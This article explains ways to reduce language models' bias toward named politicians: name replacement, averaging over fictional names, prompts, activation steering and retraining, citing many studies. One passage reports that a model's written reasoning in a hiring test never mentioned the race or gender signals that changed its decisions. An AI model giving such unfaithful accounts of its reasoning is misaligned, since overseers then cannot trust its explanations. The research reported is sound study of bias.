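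A monitoring company could use the gap to choose which articles a person should read, but a large gap wouldn't prove that information was lost. In interpreting the gap, the researchers assume that the original score already contains everything useful in the anonymous one, which they could check against actual downgrades. In political text, the original score may be the biased one, so a large gap could equally mean that the replacement removed bias. No later event can show whether an article was positive about a senator, so the company needs human readers to decide which explanation is right.

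### When the name decides the right label

Suppose a columnist writes, "Helen Marsh will hold this coalition together just as she held the last one." This is praise if Marsh's last coalition served a full term, but if it collapsed after four months, the sentence is sarcastic and should be labeled "negative".

The model instead reads: "Anna Keller will hold this coalition together just as she held the last one." Without other context, it will probably take the sentence literally and label it "positive". It would give the same label for a politician with the opposite record, so its inconsistency on this sentence is zero, although one of the two labels must be wrong. Errors from reading sarcasm literally also tend to go in one direction, so politicians whose failures attract a lot of sarcasm would look better in the company's figures than in the newspapers.

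The company could add a note that Keller's previous coalition lasted four months. This would restore the meaning, but it would also let the model, or a reader who follows the country's politics, guess who Keller is.

A name can also matter when it belongs to someone other than the target. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, Lloyd Bentsen told Dan Quayle, "Senator, you're no Jack Kennedy." Software that replaces every name would turn this into "Senator, you're no Paul Winter", which loses the insult. An operator can reduce this problem by replacing only the names of politicians whose treatment it measures, but the remaining names may then help identify those politicians, as they did in the Spanish posts.

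Older research also suggests that knowing the speaker improves some judgements. Vo and Lee (2021), in *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection*, trained a system to separate true from false claims using 3,568 examples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The system ranked a random true claim as more credible than a random false one 72.4% of the time when it used only the text of the claims and related web pages. Adding the speaker's identity raised this to 75.2%.

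The gain from keeping names is real but modest, and it is a doubtful argument for keeping them. The data contained 664 speakers, so the system could learn how often PolitiFact had rated a person's other claims false. This helps on average, but it also makes the system more likely to label a true statement false when the speaker has a bad record, which would count against it in a fairness test.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PAR*, gave a classifier background information about the politicians mentioned in news articles, such as their party, home state and scores from a trade union federation and a conservative advocacy group. The classifier correctly labelled 86.8% of articles as left, centre or right, compared with 81.6% for a BERT model without this background. The two systems differed in other ways, so the background doesn't account for the whole gap. The classifier scored 0.8 points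 higher than an otherwise similar system with more generic background facts. The researchers warn that their method might reinforce stereotypes, such as the assumption that people from Republican states are conservative.

As with party labels, such background is better evidence of an article's leaning than of how the article treats someone.

### Tasks that need the name

Name replacement assumes that the text contains what the model needs. It can't work when the model or another program has to look something up about the person. Some of these tasks nevertheless include a step that can run without the name:

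| Task | Why the name has to stay | Step that could use a fictional name |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a politician | The model needs it to recall or look up the facts. | None, unless the user supplies all the facts |
| Writing a biography | The facts belong to one particular person. | Checking the tone of the finished draft |
| Search | The query has to match the right documents. | Summarising documents the search has already found |
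| Fact-checking | The checker has to find what the person said or did. | Comparing the claim with evidence already found |

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) describes a research task in which one step needs politicians' real names and another may not. A language model lists the politicians and parties mentioned in a speech and rates the speaker's attitude towards each. Because the aim is to measure hostility between parties, the model then uses the real names, the country and the year to work out which party each politician belonged to. The researchers could have the model rate the attitudes with fictional names and match the real ones to parties separately. Whether this would make the ratings fairer is untested, and parliamentary speeches contain plenty of clues besides names.

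Name replacement is harder to apply to fact-checking, because the program needs the real name to find the evidence. A claim that Senator Marsh voted against a housing bill can be checked against the voting record, but no record exists for the replacement name, Anna Keller. If the program finds Marsh's record first and then replaces the name in both the claim and the record, the model can compare them without knowing whose vote it is. But the program chooses the evidence before it replaces the name, so a biased search could still bring up mostly unfavourable articles.

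Chat assistants benefit least from name replacement. A user who asks what Marsh has done about housing wants to know about Marsh. If the operator replaced that name with "Anna Keller", the model would invent its answer. So the operator has to give the model the real name and reduce the bias in some other way.

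## Reducing bias without retraining

An operator who has to give a model a politician's real name can still tell it how to treat that name. For tasks that don't need the real name, such as labelling sentiment, the operator can run each text with several fictional names and average the answers. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can also use activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs. None of these corrections changes the model's weights, so the model keeps its associations with each politician, and the correction has to keep them from affecting every new answer.

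### Asking the model to be neutral

The cheapest correction is an instruction such as "Judge the wording, not the person's party or record." An operator can add it through any API and pays only for the extra text in each request.

However, a model's idea of neutrality comes from the same training as its bias. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a centrist gave much the same answers as they did without that instruction. If a model's default answers already match its idea of the centre, asking it to be centrist will change little, whichever way those answers lean.

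Instructions may work better when they describe a procedure. In August 2026, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on transcripts of 100 videos from the floor of Congress. Five small open models each wrote 100-word summaries, first in response to a neutral request and then in response to requests for a liberal or conservative slant. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B before any correction:

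| Request | Factual alignment | Information coverage | Argumentative coherence | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.87 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.66 |
| Liberal slant | 1.93 | 2.06 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Conservative slant | 1.87 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.29 |

The slanted summaries were also less accurate and less complete. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, lost somewhat less accuracy, but its neutrality still fell from 4.40 to 1.30 and 2.00.

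The team tried three defences. In one, they used a step-by-step prompt to instruct the model to identify the policy under debate, list the speakers' arguments for and against it, open with a neutral description of the topic, and commit to summarising both sides. In another, called self-correction, the model wrote a draft, audited it for loaded language and partisan framing, and then rewrote it using the audit and the transcript.

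For comparison, the researchers also retrained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They then gave the retrained models the slanted requests without protective instructions.

Panchagnula and colleagues tested self-correction on a harsher set of requests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other two methods. The averages below cover all five models.

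| Request and defence | Average neutrality | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request, no defence | 4.24 | 3.64–4.66 |
| Slanted request, no defence | 1.72 | 1.20–2.46 |
| Slanted request, step-by-step prompt | 4.16 | 3.20–4.86 |
| Slanted request, DPO | 3.98 | 3.08–4.37 |
| Harsher request, first draft | 2.47 | 1.00–3.95 |
| Harsher request, after self-correction | 4.49 | 4.34–4.62 |
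| Harsher request, first draft with step-by-step prompt | 3.47 | 3.25–4.04 |
| Harsher request, step-by-step prompt and self-correction | 4.56 | 4.49–4.75 |

(The paper gives the average for slanted requests without a defence as 2.14, but the five scores it lists average 1.72.)

Retraining with DPO was no more effective on average than the step-by-step prompt, and which worked better depended on the model. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.86 with the prompt and 3.08 after DPO, while Ministral-3-14B scored 3.20 with the prompt and 4.08 after DPO. Self-correction was the most consistent method, and the summaries it produced scored slightly higher for neutrality than those written in response to a neutral request.

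The paper lists only the neutrality score for each defence, though a chart shows that the self-corrected summaries came close to the ordinary ones on the other three qualities. The paper has no such check for the step-by-step prompt or DPO, so some of those summaries may have seemed neutral because they left out the disputed points. No human scored the summaries, and the judge comes from the same model family as one of the five models.

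A bigger limitation is that these defences were tested against slant that the prompt had requested. The request and the defence are both text in the prompt, so one can override the other. A negative association with a politician's name appears without any request, and the audit may not detect it. The audit can flag a loaded word in a summary, but it may find nothing to flag when the model labels a sentence "negative" instead of "neutral", because the label contains no loaded language.

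Self-correction also takes more computation, because the model generates three texts instead of one and processes the transcript at least twice. The transcripts averaged 1,147 words, so most of the extra computation goes to processing them.

### When a working instruction stops working

The clearest evidence on whether instructions can suppress a model's associations with a name comes from research on hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied race and gender, not politics. They gave models résumés that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

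The instructions worked when the prompt contained little else, and interview rates differed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the main experiments the gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

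Meta's page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but these don't seem to have caused the gaps, which stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases.

In the Meta test, asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but adding one sentence telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An operator who had tested only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that step-by-step reasoning solved the problem.

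The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one biased setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning for these decisions contained ordinary remarks about qualifications and never mentioned race or gender.

This fragility probably extends to political bias. Developers have worked hard on race and gender bias, and Karvonen and Marks argue that biases that have received less scrutiny are likely to persist too. A news-monitoring prompt also contains plenty of context that could interact with an instruction, such as the outlet, the country and the rest of the article. An operator should therefore run the name-swap test with the complete prompt, and repeat it after any change to that prompt.

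### Averaging over several names

Averaging doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The operator chooses a fixed set of fictional names, runs the text once with each, and combines the answers. If f(s, n) is the model's score for sentence s with name n, the final score is

g(s) = (1/k) × [f(s, n₁) + f(s, n₂) + … + f(s, nₖ)]

Every politician gets the same score for the same sentence, as with a single fictional name, but the score depends less on the model's associations with any one substitute name.

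In this invented example with five names, each score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", and the company counts any score above +0.3 as positive.

| Name in place of X | "X kept the talks going after everyone else walked out." | "X will hold this coalition together just as she held the last one." |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Ruth Lindholm | +0.6 | +0.7 |
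| Clara Benedek | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Joan Whitlock | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Marta Ruiz | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The first sentence is praise. A company that used only the name Clara Benedek would have labelled it neutral, but the average is clearly positive. If the model would have scored the sentence +0.2 with Helen Marsh's real name and +0.8 with a more popular rival's, averaging over the substitute names gives both politicians +0.5. The real name has to stay out of the set, because it would count for a fifth of the average and leave a gap of 0.12 between the two politicians' scores.

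The second sentence is the earlier example that is sarcastic if Marsh's last coalition collapsed. The model misses the sarcasm in all five runs, so the average is wrong despite its high confidence.

The difference between the two sentences is easier to see if each score has three parts:

score with name j = correct score + shared error + effect of name j

Averaging shrinks only the error that comes from the individual names. If the names' effects are independent, averaging over five names reduces this error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its typical size with one name, and averaging over 20 reduces it to about 22%. The shared error stays the same however many names the company adds. The name-swap test can't detect the shared error, so the company would need to compare the scores with human labels.

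Averaging works through any API, but if the API returns only labels, the operator can only take a majority vote. The cost grows with the number of names, so with five names, a company that grades 10,000 sentences a day would pay for 50,000 requests. It can send the requests in parallel, so users needn't wait much longer.

Developers can also choose substitutes that resemble the original. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced models' reliance on a name by using similar entities, or "neighbours". For models available only through an API, they proposed having a language model find the neighbours.

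Replacing politicians' names with their neighbours could be a mistake, because the names most similar to Marine Le Pen's may belong to other far-right leaders. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models label politically similar people in similar ways, so these replacements could preserve the penalty the operator wants to remove. Fictional names, or real ones from across the political spectrum, would be safer.

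For models whose weights are available, Wang and colleagues average the neighbours' internal representations instead of the answers. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) compared this with cruder replacements on the task of identifying how two entities in a text are related, for instance that Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI. On one general dataset, the LUKE-Large model had an F1 score of 71.1 with the original names, 68.6 with the average of the neighbours, 66.6 with substituted names and 63.6 with masked names. The paper's own method, which mixes each name's representation equally with a deliberately blurred version, scored 70.4.

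They then replaced the names in the test texts with ones absent from the training data. The unmodified model's score dropped to 63.8, compared with 64.8 for the neighbour average and 66.5 for the blurred version. Keeping part of a name's meaning preserved more accuracy than hiding the name completely. But the blurred version requires training, and Mensah and colleagues note that it doesn't easily extend to large language models. The experiment also didn't measure political bias.

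An operator can average labels or scores, but not five essays. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that free-text answers can use different names, pronouns and other words but mean the same thing, and proposes comparing their conclusions, recommendations and tone rather than their wording. The operator could ask a model to merge the five essays, but the merged text might have its own slant.

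### Finding a political direction inside a model

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activation steering edits these numbers directly, which the developers of GPT or Claude could do but their API customers can't.

The first step is to find out which pattern in the activations corresponds to political leaning. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

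ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … = θ · x

Here x is the list of activations, and ŷ is the predicted political position. The researcher adjusts the weights θ until the predictions match known positions as closely as possible. The weights can then serve as a direction, because moving the activations along θ raises ŷ.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this for 552 US politicians, almost all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They asked three open models to generate a statement by each politician and recorded the activations before the statement began. They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a small component that combines information from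 different parts of the text. For Llama 2 7B, they trained 1,024 probes.

To avoid rewarding memorisation, the team minimised

Σ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights. The researchers trained the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. The best probe in each model ranked the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85 to the true order, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the scores. The same probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so the probes had learned something more general than a list of politicians.

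The prompts contained almost nothing about the politicians except their names, so a name alone was evidently enough to produce a signal of the person's politics inside the model. An operator would want to suppress that signal in tasks that require the real name.

### Shifting or removing the direction

Let v be the direction scaled to length 1, and h the activations at some point in the model. The product h · v measures how far the activations lie along the political direction. There are three common edits:

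| Edit | Formula | Effect on the position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | h′ = h + αv | Moves it by a chosen amount, α |
| Remove | h′ = h − (h · v)v | Sets it to zero |
| Set to midpoint | h′ = h − (h · v − b)v | Sets it to b, halfway between the two groups' averages |

Suppose one party's texts average 4 along this direction and the other's average 6, so the midpoint b is 5. Removing the direction would move a text at 6.4 to 0, while setting its value to b would move it to 5. Zero is further from both parties' averages than they are from each other, so removing the direction can push the model into a state it rarely encounters.

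Kim and colleagues tested shifts by generating 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, and having GPT-4o rate their slant. Larger shifts in the conservative direction produced more conservative essays. The correlation was 0.61 for Llama 2 but only about 0.4 for the other two models, and it was stronger for immigration and abortion than for free speech. Shifts that were too large made the text incoherent. An operator trying to cancel a bias would therefore have to choose the size of the shift carefully, and the best size may differ between topics.

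Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used shifts to reduce bias in two models with about 7 billion weights. They learned directions from opposing pairs of Political Compass statements, then applied a weighted combination of directions from five layers. They report that this reduced bias by about 50% on social questions, and sometimes by up to 60%, but by less than 5% on economic ones. A direction from a single layer reduced bias on economic questions by up to about 30%. Answer quality mostly held up but fell for economic prompts in Punjabi.

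These percentages rest largely on counting words. On the social scale, for example, "equality" and "rights" count as progressive, while "heritage" and "stability" count as conservative:

bias = (progressive words − conservative words) / all listed words

An answer that contains "rights" and no other listed word gets the maximum bias score of 1. If steering adds "heritage", the score falls to 0, even if the argument hasn't changed. The team also used sentiment and stance classifiers, but the fact that social bias halved is still weak evidence that the answers became fairer.

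Steering in several languages is harder because each language may have its own political direction. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) rotated the activations for other languages to line up with the English ones, then applied a single correction to all of them. They weakened the correction whenever the model's next-word prediction was uncertain. This method reduced bias more evenly across languages than separate corrections did. The researchers caution that using English as the reference could carry an English-language slant into the other languages. They tested the correction only on 7-billion-weight models with the Political Compass.

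In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tried removing the direction altogether. Tam trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe at layer 18 would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of the tweets. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the model's answers probably reflect only part of the information about party in its activations.

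Removing the direction had uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his office, but completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism and "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning about a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the weights, that partisanship may involve several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up different political concepts.

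Steered models also produced false attributions. When Tam steered the model to the right, it attributed an invented statement about tax increases to a real Republican congressman. Even with the direction removed, one completion included a false byline naming a real legal commentator. The printed examples don't include the unmodified model's completions, so it might have invented some of these anyway. A news organisation would still need to check for false attributions before using steering to write text. The risk is much smaller if the model only returns a label.

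Finding the direction takes far more computation than removing it. Tam's final experiments took more than 50 hours on a graphics processor and about 7 terabytes of storage, after more than 1,000 hours of development. Much of this went into storing every layer's activations and training extra tools to interpret the direction, so an operator who only wanted to remove it would need less. Once the direction is known, removing it from one layer takes about 8,000 multiplications for each word or part of a word, which is negligible compared with the billions the model already performs.

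### What the hiring results suggest for politics

Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint edit on four open models. They averaged the activations for each group in a set of artificial examples, used the difference between the two averages as the direction, and applied the edit at every layer. Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tested, and usually below 1. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

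The edit had a small cost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Setting the direction to zero worked for the first two models in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Operators therefore can't assume that an edit is safe for one model because it was safe for another.

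The most promising result for politics is that the edit also reduced bias when identity leaked through indirect clues. The researchers removed the names from some résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models still favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although the directions came from other examples that contained no such clues. If political directions work the same way, an edit could reduce the effect of a phrase like "IMF director" without anyone finding and replacing it.

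But the results will probably be weaker in politics. Karvonen and Marks worked with two racial groups and two genders, while a European parliament may have eight parties that can't be placed on a single scale. Most of the political directions come from US data, and Nourji (2026) calls it an open question whether models represent other countries' politics similarly. The method of finding the direction may also need to change, because in Tam's data a trained probe separated the two parties' tweets much better than the simple difference between the parties' averages did.

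A hiring decision also rarely requires information about the candidate's race, but interpreting a political text often requires information about politics. An edit that weakens the signal "this senator is a conservative" may also weaken the model's ability to interpret a sentence about conservatives. Some of the bias against a politician like Donald Trump may also come from scandals or fame, and editing a left–right direction wouldn't remove that part.

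None of the political steering experiments by Kim, Nadeem, Tam and their colleagues tested whether a sentence gets the same label under different politicians' names. An operator with an open model could find out by running the name-swap test with the steering on and off, while also checking accuracy against human labels.

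## Retraining the model to treat both sides alike

A developer, or anyone who runs an open model, can also train the model further, changing its weights so that it gives more equal answers without any correction while it runs. Researchers have tried this for race, gender and political topics. There is much less evidence on how retraining affects the treatment of named politicians.

### The argument for changing the weights

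Replacing names hides only one of the many cues that trigger a model's associations with a politician, and removing the other cues also removes information from the text. Retraining could in principle stop all of these cues from affecting the label while leaving the text complete. It could also help with tasks that need the real name, such as answering a question about a senator.

Elbouanani and colleagues briefly make a similar point, writing that more advanced mitigation would require "in-depth model adaptations". They put such changes outside the scope of their study, so this is an untested prediction. They also suggest that developers could use their results to reduce bias during training, but they did not try that either.

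Retraining could hardly beat a well-designed name replacement on the experiment's test. Using one fictional name for all politicians of the same gender already reduces inconsistency within each gender to zero. A retrained model that is still given the real names can match that score but not improve on it. Retraining would have to show an advantage on the sentences that the experiment excluded.

Retraining also doesn't necessarily delete an association. Lerner and Yvon found that fine-tuning hardly changed models' perplexity on different parties' speeches, which suggests that much of what a model learned about parties remains. Some of this is desirable, because a model without information about Marine Le Pen couldn't answer questions about her. The realistic aim is to keep the association from influencing answers where it is irrelevant, but it may still do so in situations the training didn't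 cover.

A fair comparison would run the same political sentences through the original model with real names, the original model with fictional names, and a retrained model with real names. The summary study by Panchagnula and colleagues compared retraining with prompts, but not with name replacement. The closest comparison is probably Mensah and colleagues' work on relation extraction, which measured accuracy rather than political bias.

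### Making the name useless as a clue

The simplest way to train a classifier to ignore names is to change its training data. *Few-shot learning for automated content analysis* (2023) gives an example from the German debate about sending weapons to Ukraine. In the dataset, about 90% of the cases involving Annalena Baerbock, then the foreign minister, supported deliveries. A classifier could therefore get most of those sentences right from her name alone, but it would then misclassify the rare ones in which she expressed doubts.

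To prevent this, the researchers put random names into the sentences, using the same random name whenever a person appeared twice in one sentence. A team can also keep each original sentence and add several copies with different names and the same label. If the names are random, they carry no information about the label:

P(label | name) = P(label)

Names then no longer help the classifier, so it has to learn from the wording. The researchers wanted to classify what each sentence expressed, and Baerbock's usual position could outweigh the rest of the sentence. They admit that this approach may at first seem wrong-headed, since she did support deliveries.

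A team can also penalise the model directly when its answers differ. Let f(s, n) again be the model's score for sentence s with name n, from −1 for certainly negative to +1 for certainly positive. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ × [f(s, n) − f(s, m)]²

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the human labels, and the second term measures how much its score changes when name m replaces name n. If a sentence scores +0.2 with Helen Marsh's name and +0.8 with a rival's, the squared difference is 0.36. The weight λ sets how much this difference counts relative to accuracy. If λ is zero, training does not penalize the model for treating the two politicians differently. If λ is very large, the model can achieve a low loss by giving every sentence the same score, which would be consistent across names but useless for telling sentences apart.

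According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Garg and colleagues used this kind of penalty in 2019 to make a toxic-comment classifier treat different groups alike.

Both methods can train a model to make the same errors as name replacement. If the training data gives the sentence about holding a coalition together the same label under every name, the model learns to miss the sarcasm. A team should therefore find such sentences and leave them out of the swapping.

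An operator who can only reach a large model through an API can't retrain it in any of these ways, but could train a small classifier instead. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that small models are still competitive at target-oriented sentiment classification. A media-monitoring company with a few thousand labelled sentences may do better to train a small classifier on random names than to correct a chat model.

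### Matching written answers

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests several training methods on written answers, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the racial or gender group they mention. The researchers, most of them at Meta, sorted the pairs by whether the two answers should be the same, should differ because of the group, or could do either.

They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 prompts that didn't refer to people. They then trained it with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, scores each for quality. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

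This made the answers more helpful but also widened the gaps between groups. One cause was the reward model, which scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO can't correct this bias by itself, since it only compares answers to the same prompt. For instance, if the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list for men, the model learns to write differently for each.

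The most literal remedy extends the penalty for classifiers to every word of an answer:

L = L_GRPO + λ × average of D(q, q′)

Here q and q′ are the model's probabilities for the next word under the two prompts, and D measures how far apart they are. The model did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but worse on written answers, so an operator who ran only the multiple-choice tests would have missed the problem. Its written answers to the two prompts began similarly but then diverged, often because it inserted short remarks about the person's group.

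Another method compares the rewards instead of the words:

L = ½ × (μ − μ′)²

μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts. Harmless rewording no longer counts, as long as the answers are equally good. But a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The researchers' solution was to rewrite the answers for one group so that they referred to the other, then score both sets under the same prompt. This version produced the most consistent written answers.

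All of the methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none kept the model as even-handed as it had been at the start. The starting model was unhelpful, so a developer couldn't have used it instead.

The best method could work for only some text about politicians, because its rewriting step changes their names. A summary of a supplied speech still makes sense if the speaker's name changes from Helen Marsh to Tom Reed. But an answer about Marsh's voting record would become false, and its score might drop because of the errors rather than bias.

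### Blurring the name instead of hiding it

Mensah and colleagues blur names with a method they call variational, which penalizes the model during training for relying on a name's details.

A language model first converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. For the words in a name, the method adds a small network that turns the embedding x into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It then draws a random version of the name:

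z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Finally, it mixes the random version with the original:

x′ = (1 − β) × x + β × z

All other words keep their original embeddings. Mensah and colleagues got the best results with β = 0.5, an equal mix. As an invented example, suppose that for one number in the list, x is 2.0, μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.9. If the noise is +1, z is 1.3 and the model receives 1.65. If the noise is −1, z is −0.5 and the model receives 0.75. The model receives a slightly different version of the name each time, so it can learn that Microsoft is probably a large company but can't easily memorise a fixed answer for it.

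The training loss has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

L = L_task + α × L_VIB

L_VIB measures how far each name's μ is from 0 and its σ is from 1. If every name had exactly those values, z would contain no information about who or what the name refers to. L_task rewards correct answers, so it preserves the information that helps with the task. The method adjusts α during training to balance the two.

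The comparison with name replacement is clearest on BioRED, a set of biomedical texts. The scores below are for LUKE-Large, out of 100. The last column gives its scores on texts where the researchers substituted names that did not occur in the training data.

| Method | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Masked names | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Substituted names | 56.2 | 46.7 |
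| Average of similar names | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Variational method | 61.2 | 58.7 |

The variational method beat both masking and substitution in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, three datasets, and both original and new names. It usually beat averaging similar names too, but with RoBERTa-Large and new names, the two tied on BioRED and averaging was slightly ahead on the general dataset.

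These results are only weak evidence about politics. In relation extraction, the type of entity matters a lot because only certain kinds of things can invest in or employ one another. A sentence's sentiment towards a politician usually depends much less on who the politician is, so hiding the name removes less useful information. The scores also don't show whether the method would close the gap between Le Pen and Ardern, because a model can be accurate on average and still treat one side worse.

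The method has a useful by-product, σ, which is larger when the model relied more on the context and less on the name. On financial texts with new names, the overall score was 74.0, but it was only 54.6 for the tenth of examples with the largest variance. In many of those texts, the context evidently wasn't enough. A political version could use σ to pick out sentences for a person to read.

### Political Consistency Training

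Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a model to treat the political left and right alike. They focused on bias that shows only when answers are compared. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long critique that ranged from colonialism to sexual shame. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements. A reader could defend either answer, but the difference between them favours one side.

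To measure this, the team chose 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, or *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They asked about both topics in each pair with the same wording, for example "Tell me how bad X is" or "Argue that X is right". Four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five templates gave 1,000 paired prompts. GPT-5.5 then scored the answers in two ways:

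- For Sentiment Consistency, it read both answers together and decided whether their tone and framing showed no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It had a list of 38 techniques to look for, such as adding caveats to only one side or writing that one politician "stated" something while another "claimed" it.
- For Helpfulness Consistency, it read each answer separately and decided whether it was unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

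A model can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If it hedges every answer, it treats both sides equally but doesn't help any user much. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came close to this. It scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, the highest of any Claude model in the study, but only 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency. A model that enthusiastically argues for whatever position the user requests gets a high helpfulness score, but its tone may still differ between the sides. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.2% for helpfulness and 34.7% for sentiment.

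The name Helpfulness Consistency is slightly misleading, because the score is an average. A model that fully helped the left and refused every request from the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. This matters less at high scores, because at 95% one side can be at most 10 points ahead of the other.

### How the training works

The team began with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick out roughly 500 topics with a clear left–right divide. They used these topics to make 500 prompts to train helpfulness and 500 to train balance. The helpfulness prompts are questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The balance prompts are neutral requests of the form "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

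For each balance prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors. It was told to write one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist, while appearing objective and making no false claims. During training, Gemini also judged each new answer, placing it on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor) and scoring its substance from 0 to 2.

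The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

r = r_help(h) for helpfulness prompts

r = r_bias(b) × r_aux(h_aux) for balance prompts

In the first line, h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5. The reward rises from −4 for an incoherent answer to +2 for one that argues the requested case with evidence and a measured tone. A generic answer without specific evidence gets −0.5.

In the second line, b is the position between the anchors and h_aux is the score for substance. Multiplying the two values gives these rewards:

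| Position between the anchors | No real substance | Sits on the fence | Reaches a real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left or right | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Somewhat left or right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a balanced answer with no content gets no reward. A somewhat slanted answer with a real conclusion gets more than a balanced one that doesn't take a position. A balanced answer with a real conclusion gets twice the reward of any alternative.

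The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO. Suppose the model writes four answers to the same prompt, which receive scores of 12, 6, 4 and 2. The average is 6, so the training makes the first answer more likely, leaves the second about as likely as before, and makes the other two less likely. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

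Each balance prompt has its own two anchors, and the judge scores each helpfulness answer separately, so the training never compares a pair of answers, despite its name. The model becomes more consistent because the training pushes every answer toward the same standard. This approach doesn't require a perfect counterpart for every topic, but its results depend heavily on the anchors and the judge.

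### What changed

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
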